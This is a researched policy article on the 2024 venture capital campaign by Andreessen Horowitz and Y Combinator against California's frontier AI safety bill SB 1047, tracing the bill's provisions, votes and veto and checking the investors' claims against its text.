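# The venture capital campaign against California's SB 1047

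## What SB 1047 proposed and how it went through the legislature

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill meant to prevent catastrophes from the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. The bill would have required companies training such models to test them for dangerous abilities and follow a written plan of safeguards, and the state's Attorney General could have sued those that failed to comply. It would have worked much like a national rule, because it covered any company doing business in California, wherever it was based, and Congress had passed nothing comparable. The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

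Venture capital firms, several companies that train the largest AI models, and some members of Congress campaigned hard against SB 1047. Governor Newsom also had his own views about regulating AI. His veto is therefore weak evidence of whose opposition mattered. Determining that requires knowing what the bill contained at each stage and how legislators voted before and after the campaign began.

Wiener published an outline in September 2023 as SB 294, an "intent bill", which states what the legislature means to do but imposes no duties. He introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The April draft of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) lists state senators Roth and Stern as coauthors. Wiener argued that AI developers had admitted the risks and promised to manage them, but that nobody could hold them to the promise. In a statement his office released after the veto, he said voluntary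 commitments are "not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public."

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and a "sponsor" is an outside group that helps draft the bill and lobbies for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco nonprofit that organized a widely signed statement in 2023 ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice is a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy. Economic Security Project Action works mainly on guaranteed income and corporate power rather than AI, but the bill's plan for public computing was close to its usual concerns.

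Supporters of the bill included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI. Opponents included the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Y Combinator (YC), the AI developers OpenAI, Google and Meta, academics such as Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, and a group of California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

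### Which models the bill covered

The bill set a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) for training a model. A model above the threshold was a "covered model", and the bill placed duties on its developer. A startup that trained a small model or built a product on someone else's model fell below the threshold.

A rule of thumb in the field gives a sense of the size. Training takes about six operations for every parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and every token (a fragment of a word) in the training text. A model with one trillion parameters that reads 17 trillion tokens needs

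6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 operations,

which is just over the line. A leading AI chip of 2024 managed something like 4 × 10^14 operations a second in real training runs. At that speed 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or most of a year on 10,000 chips. If a chip cost two dollars an hour to rent, the bill for computing would come to roughly $140 million. These are loose figures, and the price of computing falls every year, but they show why only a handful of companies could expect to cross the threshold in 2024.

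The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations matched the one in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, above which developers had to report to the federal government. Wiener said his bill drew heavily on that order. The threshold was also higher than the amount of computing developers were known to have used for models then on the market, so the bill's duties would apply to the next generation of models and not to existing ones. Computing power is a practical measure because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training a model, but can only find out what the model can do by training and testing it.

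Computing power is only a proxy for danger, and as training methods improve, a later model can match an earlier one with fewer operations. To account for this, the drafters wrote the version that passed the Senate to also cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That clause made it harder to tell which models the bill covered, and in June Wiener settled on a simpler test that combined the 10^26 threshold with a training cost above $100 million.

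The bill also dealt with copies and modified versions of covered models, which later drafts called "covered model derivatives". A model can be modified by fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts it to some purpose. These provisions mattered most for open-weight models (often called "open source"), whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and cut them off, but it can do neither once it has published the parameters. Any duty that continued after other people obtained a model was therefore a greater burden on open-weight developers.

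### What developers would have had to do

The bill tied all its duties to "critical harm", its term for catastrophic damage. The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. It also covered damage on the same scale by a model acting on its own in a way that would be criminal for a person, and other threats of comparable severity. The bill did not cover biased hiring software, deepfakes or lost jobs.

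*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, summarized a design that changed little before the Senate voted. The bill would require safeguards from developers and from companies that rent out computing power. It would also create a public computing cluster and a new state body to oversee developers.

The bill exempted a developer from most of its duties if, before training, the developer could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model would have a "hazardous capability", an ability that makes critical harm significantly easier to cause. The law firm Foley & Lardner, in *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, described the early form of this exemption, which the first drafts called a "positive safety determination". The developer had to leave a margin for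 safety and allow for changes that people might make to the model after training. By May the drafters had renamed the exemption a "limited duty exemption".

A developer that could not claim the exemption had to do three main things before training began. It had to protect the model against theft and misuse. It had to be able to carry out a full shutdown of the model, which opponents called a "kill switch"; Wiener later made explicit that this requirement covered only models under the developer's control. It also had to adopt a safety and security protocol, a written plan stating which tests it would run, which results would cause concern and how it would respond. The plan had to give "reasonable assurance", a phrase lawyers argued about all summer, that the developer would not produce or release a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

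Under the bill, a developer had to test a model after training it to find out whether it had a hazardous capability. If it did, the developer had to put safeguards in place before releasing it, and could not release it if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

After a model's release, the bill also required the developer to certify to the state each year, under penalty of perjury, that it was complying. Perjury, a felony in California, means stating as true something one knows to be false. The developer also had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a failure of its controls. The certificates and reports would have gone to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology that would also have issued guidance.

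SB 1047 would also have barred developers from stopping employees who wanted to tell state officials that a model was dangerous or that the company was breaking the law, and from punishing those who did. It would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check whether a customer intended to train a covered model.

The bill gave enforcement to the Attorney General, who could bring a civil suit and, in the Senate's version, did not have to wait for a disaster to do so. A developer violated the bill if it skipped its testing or ignored its own protocol, and a court could order it to stop or impose a penalty set as a share of the cost of developing the model. This pre-harm enforcement gave the bill much of its force, because a company facing liability only after a catastrophe might gamble that none would happen, or might not have the money to pay for one that did.

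The bill proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups that could not afford large-scale computing. This provision placed no requirements on developers and drew little criticism.

Wiener changed several of these duties in the Assembly. The official summary of the final text, reproduced in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, includes neither a Frontier Model Division nor a certificate under penalty of perjury. The bill would have required developers to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. The final text also gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation.

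### How the bill moved through Sacramento

California's legislature has a 40-member Senate and an 80-member Assembly, and a bill has to pass both in identical form. It starts in its author's house, where the rules committee sends it to one or more policy committees. These specialize by subject, hear witnesses from both sides and vote on whether the bill should go further. They rarely kill a bill whose author belongs to the majority party, but authors often accept changes to get the votes.

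A bill that would cost the state money then goes to the appropriations committee. If the cost exceeds a modest limit, the committee puts the bill on its "suspense file". Weeks later, it decides hundreds of these bills in a single sitting, with no new testimony and often no explanation. Legislative leaders can use the suspense file to kill a bill quietly or to insist on changes. SB 1047 went onto the file in both houses and came out amended each time.

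The floor vote comes next. An ordinary bill needs a majority of all seats, 21 in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The other house then repeats the process. If it changes the text, the bill returns to its first house for a "concurrence" vote on the new version. Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times, five times in each house.

The dates and counts below, apart from the 2023 outline, come from the copy of the legislature's official history at BillSponsor.

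| Date | Step | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Wiener publishes an outline as SB 294 | |
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate floor | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
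| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Assembly floor | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate floor, concurrence | 30–9 |
| 9 September | The bill reaches the governor | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill | |

SB 1047 passed both houses comfortably in August, though press accounts differ on the exact votes. Some give 49–15 for the Assembly and 29–9 for the Senate. California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), which lists every member who voted, records 48 ayes and 16 noes, and the legislature's history gives 30–9 for the Senate. Members can sometimes change a vote after the roll call, which might explain the different Assembly figure, but the clerks noted such changes under several other bills that day and none under SB 1047.

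Nine Republicans and seven Democrats cast the 16 votes against the bill, while two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted for it. Another 13 members had answered the roll that morning but did not vote on SB 1047. By late August, the bill had lost some of Wiener's fellow Democrats, but far too few to defeat it.

In the spring, only one legislator voted against SB 1047 across three committees and the Senate floor. More voted no in July, and more still in August. The campaign against the bill may have been gaining ground, but it is also possible that legislators had started paying attention because the bill had become famous, or that Republicans opposed it for their own reasons. The opponents never came close to winning a vote, but they did get the text changed, and the governor vetoed the bill.

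A governor normally has 12 days to act on a bill. For bills passed at the end of a two-year session, the deadline is 30 September, the date given in *A delicate balance*, a note on the veto by the law firm Linklaters. A bill that the governor neither signs nor vetoes by then becomes law. Newsom therefore had to veto SB 1047 to stop it, and he did so one day before the deadline.

The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, which is 27 votes in the Senate (California State Senate, *Governor's Vetoes*, 2024) and 54 in the Assembly. The Senate's 30 votes for the bill in August would have been enough, but the Assembly's 48 were six short. A joint rule printed in the Assembly's daily file that October gives legislators 60 calendar days, not counting joint recess, to consider a veto (California State Assembly, 2024). They had not overridden a governor in more than forty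 years, and they let the deadline pass without a vote.

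## The investors and how they mobilized founders

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Y Combinator (YC) led the investors who opposed SB 1047. Neither firm would have had to comply with the bill, but both were concerned about the startups they partly owned and those startups' continued access to models that others had paid to train.

a16z is one of the larger venture capital firms in Silicon Valley. In a 14-page letter to Wiener dated 2 August 2024, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) put its committed capital at more than $35 billion. The firm told him that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI development firms, including developers of open-weight models. A few of these might one day train a model large enough for the bill to cover. Startups that build on open-weight models would have felt the bill indirectly, if a developer such as Meta stopped publishing its parameters for fear of what other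 people might do with them.

The National Venture Capital Association, the industry's trade group, supplied another reason for concern in its own letter to Governor Newsom. Venture funds generally last ten to fifteen years, NVCA (2024) told him, so an investor buying into a startup in 2024 had to think about the law in the 2030s. a16z cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. A startup that trained at a hundredth of the bill's 10^26 threshold and kept up with that growth would reach the threshold in

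ln 100 / ln 4.1 ≈ 3.3 years.

The bill would still not have covered its model unless training also cost more than $100 million, which is more than most startups ever spend on anything. But the sum helps explain why an investor in small model developers could see a rule aimed at large ones as a future problem.

YC is a startup incubator whose alumni include Airbnb and Stripe. It takes in about 500 startups a year, according to Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator's Luther Lowe* (2024). YC gives each one advice, introductions and a standard investment ($500,000 in 2024) in return for a stake. The bill's $100 million cost test was 200 times that amount. Founders stay in YC's network for years after they finish the program, and many later raise money from investors they met through it. When YC's policy team contacts a founder, the request comes from a shareholder.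 These ties made YC unusually good at collecting signatures, but they are also a reason to give those signatures less weight than the same number of unprompted letters.

Both firms spoke for small companies but also owned stakes in OpenAI, according to *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. OpenAI was one of the largest AI developers and one of the few companies that could expect to train a covered model soon.

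### Little Tech and "misuses, not models"

Garry Tan, YC's chief executive, popularized the phrase "little tech", and other venture capitalists took it up. The idea is that startups and technology giants want different things from government, and that politicians mostly hear from the giants because they can afford lobbyists. YC hired Luther Lowe as its head of public policy in 2023 to correct this. Lowe had spent years at Yelp, the business-review company, campaigning against what Yelp saw as Google's habit of favoring its own search results.

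YC's version of the argument began with competition policy. In *Why YC went to DC*, Tan called for an open market in apps and praised federal regulators for moving to ban agreements that stop employees from joining a rival. a16z also used the slogan "little tech." Its co-founder, Marc Andreessen, called Donald Trump the best presidential candidate for little tech, while Tan supported Kamala Harris, but both opposed SB 1047.

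The investors' argument against the bill started with the cost of compliance. A large company already employs lawyers who can prepare a safety protocol and an annual certificate, while a startup has to hire outside counsel. a16z told Wiener that even well-funded AI startups spend most of their money on computing. Large companies can also lobby over how regulators define the key terms. The investors concluded that the bill would entrench the biggest developers, and a16z partner Anjney Midha called it "blatant regulatory capture".

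This reasoning would be sound for a rule that applied to all AI companies, but SB 1047 had a high threshold, so the investors needed to show how it would hurt startups. They argued that the threshold would catch more companies as computing became cheaper, that a startup could incur duties by modifying a covered model, and that open-weight developers would stop publishing. The last argument applied even if the bill covered no startups, and it was the one founders later repeated most often in their own words.

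The large companies' behavior fit poorly with the charge of regulatory capture. Transformer reported that no Big Tech company had publicly supported the bill and that every major AI company either lobbied against it or belonged to a trade group that did. The article acknowledged that companies don't necessarily share all of their trade groups' positions. Still, companies that expected the bill to protect them from competition would have had little reason to fight it.

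a16z also objected to the bill on principle. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, argued that there should be "zero liability at the model layer". In his view a model is a neutral tool, like a database, and the law should pursue the people who misuse it. He compared the bill to holding a carmaker responsible for an accident caused by a driver who had modified the car. He wanted the government to spend more on defenses against AI-assisted attacks and to encourage open-weight development. He thought it highly unlikely that models would go rogue and build weapons of mass destruction.

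Midha applied the same principle to the $100 million test, which Wiener had just added to reassure startups. He asked whether the cost of a model included researchers' salaries, data and earlier training runs. But his main complaint was that the bill still used the test to determine which models to regulate, when he thought the law should regulate only how people used them.

The case for regulating how models are used is that one model can serve millions of harmless purposes and a few terrible ones, and its developer cannot foresee them all. The a16z letter added that federal law already criminalized bioweapons and large cyberattacks. The case against is that prosecution after a mass-casualty attack comes too late, and that only the developer can test the model before anyone else gets it. SB 1047 rested on this second view throughout, so no change to its thresholds or penalties could have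 satisfied anyone who shared Midha's view.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content" (quoted in Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). Hendrycks was not a neutral judge of their motives, but a16z's August letter is consistent with his remark. The firm asked Wiener to reconsider the certificate under penalty of perjury and raised many other objections, but proposed no replacement text.

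### When the investors entered the fight

In his open letter of 1 July 2024, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) wrote that YC was among the first groups he had asked, in 2023, for comments on what became the bill, and that he was still waiting for its detailed suggestions. He said a16z became involved only "later in the legislative process". This is Wiener's account, and it suited him to present YC as having passed up its chance to comment. But YC hired Lowe at about the time Wiener published the outline, so it had someone whose job was to respond.

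Trade groups for the largest technology companies had opposed the bill since February, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024), but startups and a16z partners became vocal only in the month or so before 7 June. The investors had barely begun to campaign publicly when the Senate voted almost unanimously on 21 May, so the vote is weak evidence of how much influence they had.

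Some founders organized before the investors did, or without them. Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund, talked to Wiener's office early on. He told Bloomberg Law that he and others went public because they felt the office was not taking their concerns seriously enough. Developers who followed "effective accelerationism", a movement that opposes slowing AI down, also tried to rally other engineers. In the spring, the newsletter From the New World was already calling on readers to block the bill.

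Midha claimed in June that startups, founders and investors felt "blindsided". Many founders probably did, since few people who run small companies read state bills. The claim is harder to believe about YC, if Wiener's account is right, and it was not true of Lengerich.

Wiener had started to make concessions by then. He held a town hall on 30 May and a separate roundtable with startup founders, and promised to clarify that developers would not have to be able to shut down open-weight models they no longer controlled. He made that promise before YC sent its letter and a16z published its appeal to podcast listeners, so neither can have caused it, although earlier public complaints by a16z partners may have contributed.

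### The podcast and the form letter

a16z turned to its own audience first. Midha discussed the bill on the firm's podcast, and on 19 June a16z published an edited version of the conversation. The interviewer asked what founders, engineers and "everyday people" could do. Midha told them to read the bill, which he said was not very long. Californians among them should then call their Assembly member and ask for a no vote in August. Finally, he urged everyone to post about it on Twitter, where he believed many state and national legislators paid attention.

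The firm then made the second step easier by launching a website, stopsb1047.com. The site had a form letter for visitors to send to their representatives and a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". Wiener included a website in his list of the two firms' statements about the bill, so the site was online by 1 July.

a16z also released an open letter of its own in late June, about a week before Wiener replied. Goldman quoted its central claim, that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment and small business. The timing suggests that it may have been the same text as the form letter on the website.

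It is uncertain how much of this reached the Assembly. Transformer described the form letter but did not say how many people sent it, and a16z's published conversation with Midha gives no figure for calls. Legislative staff often tally form letters without reading them closely, so the number sent would matter more than the wording. Without that number, the podcast and the website are mainly evidence of how hard a16z tried.

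### Y Combinator's letter

In June 2024, Y Combinator wrote a letter to California lawmakers and asked AI startups to sign it. Politico shared the letter, and other outlets had covered it by 24 June (Silicon Republic, *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*, 2024).

ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that more than 140 technology companies signed the letter, while The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports more than 130 startup founders. The counts may differ because one is of companies and the other is of people. Either number is large for a letter about a state bill. It is a little over a quarter of the number of startups YC admits in a year, although the press accounts do not establish that every signatory had gone through YC. They also do not give the number of startups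 that YC asked to sign, so the signature count does not show what share of founders agreed with the letter.

The signatories credited Wiener with some useful amendments but said their main concerns remained. They wanted responsibility for misuse to fall on the people who misused a model. They called the computing threshold a poor measure for a changing technology, the bill's terms too vague, and the shutdown requirement a possible "de facto ban on open-source AI development". They also predicted that companies would leave California. In the most contentious passage, about perjury, they wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this categorically false and a scare tactic.

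ITPro described the signatories as companies developing AI in fields that included healthcare and finance. It is very unlikely that any of them had trained a model near the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Wiener wrote in July that no publicly released model had used that many. a16z had a strong incentive to name a startup that was close, but its August letter listed only three models that it believed had passed 3 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of the threshold. These were Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4.

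a16z did tell Wiener that many AI startups, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. It named none of them. A company that raises $100 million spreads it over salaries, experiments and several models, and the bill counted the cost of training a single model. Some startup in a16z's portfolio may have been planning a run on that scale, but the firm gave no example.

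The YC signatories were therefore objecting to a bill that, at the time, would have put its main duties on other companies. They could still sincerely object, since a startup that builds a medical product on Meta's free model has good reason to care whether Meta keeps releasing models. But such a startup knows no more than anyone else about how Meta would react, so 140 signatures from companies like it are not independent estimates of the risk. The letter was better evidence of founders' fears, some of which came from what the investors had told them about the bill.

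Lowe also went through YC's list of companies and asked those that the bill might affect to tell the Assembly Judiciary Committee they opposed it. Bloomberg reported the request but not how many startups acted on it. The committee approved the bill on 2 July by nine votes to one.

Legislators may still have noticed who was writing. Nichole Rocha, a technology policy advocate who followed the bill, told Bloomberg that big companies often fight bills but that she had never seen the startup community join in. A legislator can dismiss Google's objections as self-interest more easily than those of a founder from the district who employs six people.

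Wiener answered the letter on 1 July in a reply addressed to the leadership of both YC and a16z. He responded to YC's claims one by one, along with several of a16z's. He complained that the firms had spread inaccurate statements to founders, and again invited both to send him amendments. A few days later he told Goldman that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is", and compared the two sides to the rival gangs in *West Side Story*.

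### The July event

In late July, Lowe invited every AI founder who lived in Wiener's San Francisco district to an event at YC's headquarters, and more than 100 founders came. Wiener attended, along with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and Jonathan Kanter, the head of antitrust at the Justice Department. Khan and Kanter were known for taking on the largest technology companies, so their presence suited YC's claim to speak for the smaller ones.

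Wiener spoke from the stage while Tan sat in the front row. The two did not debate the bill, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report that also appeared in GovTech as *Will California's Proposed AI Models Act Stifle Innovation?* Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research team Google Brain, was a surprise speaker. He compared requiring AI developers to guarantee that nobody could misuse their programs to requiring the same of electric motor makers, and said that under such a rule, "I would stop making electric motors."

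Jeremy Nixon, chief executive of the startup Omniscience AI, asked Wiener whether the bill might discourage companies from releasing models, as he believed regulation had done in Europe. Meta had recently said it would hold back future models there. Wiener thought his bill was unlikely to have that effect because it was much narrower than the European law. He also told the audience he was open to further amendments, including some that the AI developer Anthropic had proposed that week. Tan said afterwards that he still disagreed with Wiener. Khan would not comment on the bill but said it was important to keep the AI industry open.

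Bloomberg later wrote that the founders had come to "lambast" the bill. The Chronicle described a calmer event, at which one founder asked a skeptical question and Ng made the sharpest attack. The Chronicle's reporter was covering the event itself, while Bloomberg's article was a profile of Lowe, published in October when he was claiming some credit for the veto. Some founders probably came to hear Khan or to meet one another, so attendance is not a good measure of opposition.

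After the event, Lowe wrote up the founders' concerns in a memo for legislators and had it distributed widely in Sacramento. He stressed that most of the attendees were Wiener's constituents and ran startups "directly impacted by the proposed legislation". The second claim is harder to accept, because founders who only used covered models could expect, at most, an indirect effect.

### The requests for a veto

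After the legislature passed the bill, the investors had only Governor Newsom left to persuade. NVCA wrote to him on 12 September on behalf of what it described as hundreds of venture firms and portfolio companies. Its president, Bobby Franklin, warned that compliance costs and legal risk would send investment to other states and countries, but he didn't discuss any of the bill's provisions. At Lowe's urging, Tan sent Newsom a letter on 26 September asking for a veto. Individual investors opposed the bill too, including Ron Conway, a veteran San Francisco investor.

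Opponents also collected signatures in public. The *Open Letter* to Newsom had 228 entries by mid-September, and anyone could add a name through an online form. A stretch of 26 consecutive words, starting with the claim that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development", is identical to the passage that Goldman had quoted from a16z's open letter in June. No organizer's name appears on the letter to Newsom. Somebody at a16z may have drafted it for other people to sign, or whoever wrote it may have borrowed the firm's language.

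Three signatories worked for a16z or its cryptocurrency arm, and partners at several other venture firms also signed. Well-known academics were at the top of the list. Employees of Meta, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI appeared further down, as did several students and five people from the Abundance Institute, a think tank that opposes most AI regulation. At least four people signed twice. Six people from Kindo, a software startup, account for nine entries.

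This list included startups that made models, which the YC letter is not known to have done. Seven entries came from Black Forest Labs, which develops image generators and had just raised money from a16z. Two leaders of Nous Research, which fine-tunes open-weight language models, also signed. One of them, Jeffrey Quesnelle, wrote that the company had begun moving its corporate offices out of California because of the bill. Neither startup was known for models on the scale of GPT-4. Nous had a more direct interest than most because the bill had rules for companies that fine-tuned covered models. However, only companies that used very large amounts of computing power for fine-tuning would have become responsible for the result.

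Many founders added messages to the governor. Cole Roberts, who runs a healthcare startup called Tulip Trials, wrote that his company could not do its work without open-source AI. Yuriy Dybskiy of Puma.tech thought that a small startup could compete with large companies only by using open-source models. Others wrote only that the bill would destroy innovation. The founders who gave reasons mostly worried about losing access to free models, and few of them expected to train a covered model themselves.

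### Founders who did not join

Some founders backed the bill. After the veto, the bill's sponsors named the startups Imbue, Magic and Notion among its supporters, along with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who had praised the bill. Notion sells workplace software that relies on other companies' models. Imbue and Magic were training their own models, so they were more likely than most of YC's signatories to reach the threshold one day.

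Others agreed with some of the bill's aims but not with its text. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, told Goldman that making developers more accountable was consistent with his company's earlier positions. He objected that the drafters had pictured only large companies training large models. Public bodies, charities and groups of researchers train them too, and he thought the bill made no sensible provision for these other developers.

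Three named startups are far fewer than the 140 that signed YC's letter, and among founders who had a view, more probably opposed the bill than supported it. But nobody surveyed a random sample of founders. YC and a16z had staff, mailing lists and a financial relationship with the founders they asked, while the bill's supporters had no investor of comparable size recruiting startups for them. A founder trying to raise money in 2024 also had little to gain from contradicting two of the best-connected investors in the industry. The thousands who signed nothing may have agreed, disagreed or, most likely, not read the bill.

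## The campaign's claims checked against the bill

YC sent legislators a letter about SB 1047 in June, Wiener replied to YC and a16z on 1 July, and a16z answered him on 2 August. They disagreed mainly about five claims: that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, that startups would have to comply, that the shutdown duty would in effect ban open-weight models, that companies would leave California, and that the wording was too vague.

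The bill changed while a16z and YC were campaigning against it. LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which lists every version, shows new texts on 5 June, 20 June and 3 July. a16z published its interview with Midha on 19 June, when the 5 June text was current. YC addressed its letter to Ash Kalra and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees. A Politico newsletter, *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), reported on the letter one day after the 20 June text came out, so most signatories who had read the bill had probably seen only the older text. Wiener defended the 20 June text and a16z criticized the 3 July text, but the passages a16z quoted about covered models are substantively the same in both.

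The fullest guide to the June wording is the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a staff analysis that prints the new text beside the wording it replaced. The committee's staff liked the bill, so the weaknesses they admitted deserve some weight.

### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

YC's signatories based their warning about jail on the annual certificate, which developers had to sign under penalty of perjury. In his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener replied that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement. He wrote that a good-faith mistake is not perjury, and neither is a wrong prediction about a model's performance or the harm it goes on to cause.

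a16z (2024) mostly accepted this. It told Wiener he was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, though it preferred California's own term, willfulness, which it defined as a willingness to commit the act together with knowledge of the facts. Its objection was to what a company's officers would have to swear. The annual certificate had to describe the nature and magnitude of the critical harms that a model might reasonably cause. It also had to assess the risk that the developer's safety protocol would fail to prevent them. a16z thought officers would have to make judgment calls about which dangers to include, and could face prosecution for leaving out some dire but unlikely one.

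YC's claim was false. A developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed perjury, even if a disaster followed, because he did not know his statement was untrue when he signed it. a16z's narrower worry was reasonable. Suppose an officer swears that the risk of a model helping to make a bioweapon is very low, but an employee has written a memo putting it at one in ten. The officer may have disagreed with the memo, but a prosecutor could use it to argue that he knew his statement was false. A conviction would still be difficult, because the state would have to prove what he believed.

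Neither side mentioned section 125 of California's Penal Code, which treats an unqualified statement of something one does not know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood. This makes it dangerous to swear to an uncertain estimate as fact. An officer could protect himself by presenting estimates as estimates, but would want a lawyer to check the wording. Critics outside the investment firms had the same concern. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, an essay on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, asked how a team could make such a declaration when leading researchers were not sure what harms models might cause.

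a16z also predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative. It cited accounting research in which analysts made worse decisions once companies disclosed more than a certain amount. This is a fair criticism of the certificate as a safety measure, whatever one thinks about the threat of prison.

The campaign was inconsistent about the claim about jail. In the introduction to Midha's interview, a16z wrote that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the state could land a developer in jail, which is roughly correct if the developer does it knowingly. NVCA (2024) used almost the same words in a letter of opposition. But later in the interview, Midha complained about liability for what "downstream users" do and then said no rational founder would "risk jail time", which repeats YC's mistake. Chamber of Progress'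 *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* went further. It correctly noted that perjury in California carries up to four years' imprisonment. But it also described a hypothetical hacker who writes his own malicious code and uses a model only to write an email, and suggested that the model's developer might face a perjury investigation, even though the developer in this example has made no false statement to anyone.

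Wiener removed the perjury clause in August.

### Whether startups had to comply

Wiener wrote that startups were not covered because the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. a16z replied that the bill also applied to fine-tuning of models "regardless of training costs".

a16z was right about this. Under the June text, a developer could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and no cost test applied. Wiener mentioned this route elsewhere in his letter, where he referred to "massive amounts of compute", but he left it out when he told startups they were safe.

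a16z then made a much broader claim. The bill set no minimum for covered model derivatives, it wrote, so anyone who had a covered model and "modifies it in any way will be subject to the law". This confuses the model with the company responsible for it. The bill put its duties on the "developer", and the June text defined a developer as a person who performs the initial training of a covered model, either from scratch or by fine-tuning an existing one with enough computing power to cross the threshold. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) shows that the final text kept this definition and added cost to it.

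For example, suppose a medical startup downloads an open-weight covered model and fine-tunes it on patient records with 10^22 operations. That is one three-thousandth of the fine-tuning threshold and would cost about $14,000 at $2 a chip-hour. The startup's version is a covered model derivative, but the startup is not its developer, so it doesn't have to write a protocol or sign a certificate. Those duties fall on the company that trained the original model, which has to consider in advance what people like the startup's engineers might do with it. The absence of a minimum for derivatives therefore added to the burden on companies such as Meta, but not on the startups that modified their models.

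a16z had better grounds to worry about the Frontier Model Division, which could change the computing thresholds from 2027. The firm said the bill set "no requirements or guardrails" on this power. That was too strong. The division had to follow scientific literature and accepted standards and aim at the models posing the greatest risk, and it could not touch the $100 million test. But no cost test protected companies that did fine-tuning. The committee's staff had themselves explained why the division might want a lower threshold there. Using leaked figures, they estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI reported that fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. A regulator who took that comparison seriously might have set a threshold that ordinary startups would cross. The final text closed this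 gap by requiring that fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million.

### What cheaper computing would have done

a16z called it "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover a large number of startups. Its reason was that computing gets cheaper and developers use more of it every year. The first part of that reason points the wrong way, as some arithmetic shows.

If we again assume that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training with 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. A fine-tune of 3 × 10^25 operations takes about 21 million chip-hours and costs about $42 million. The table shows what happens as the rental price falls if chip speed stays the same.

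| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Smallest new model covered | Cost of a 3 × 10^25 fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | just over 10^26 operations | $42 million |
| $1.00 | $69 million | about 1.4 × 10^26 | $21 million |
| $0.50 | $35 million | about 2.9 × 10^26 | $10 million |

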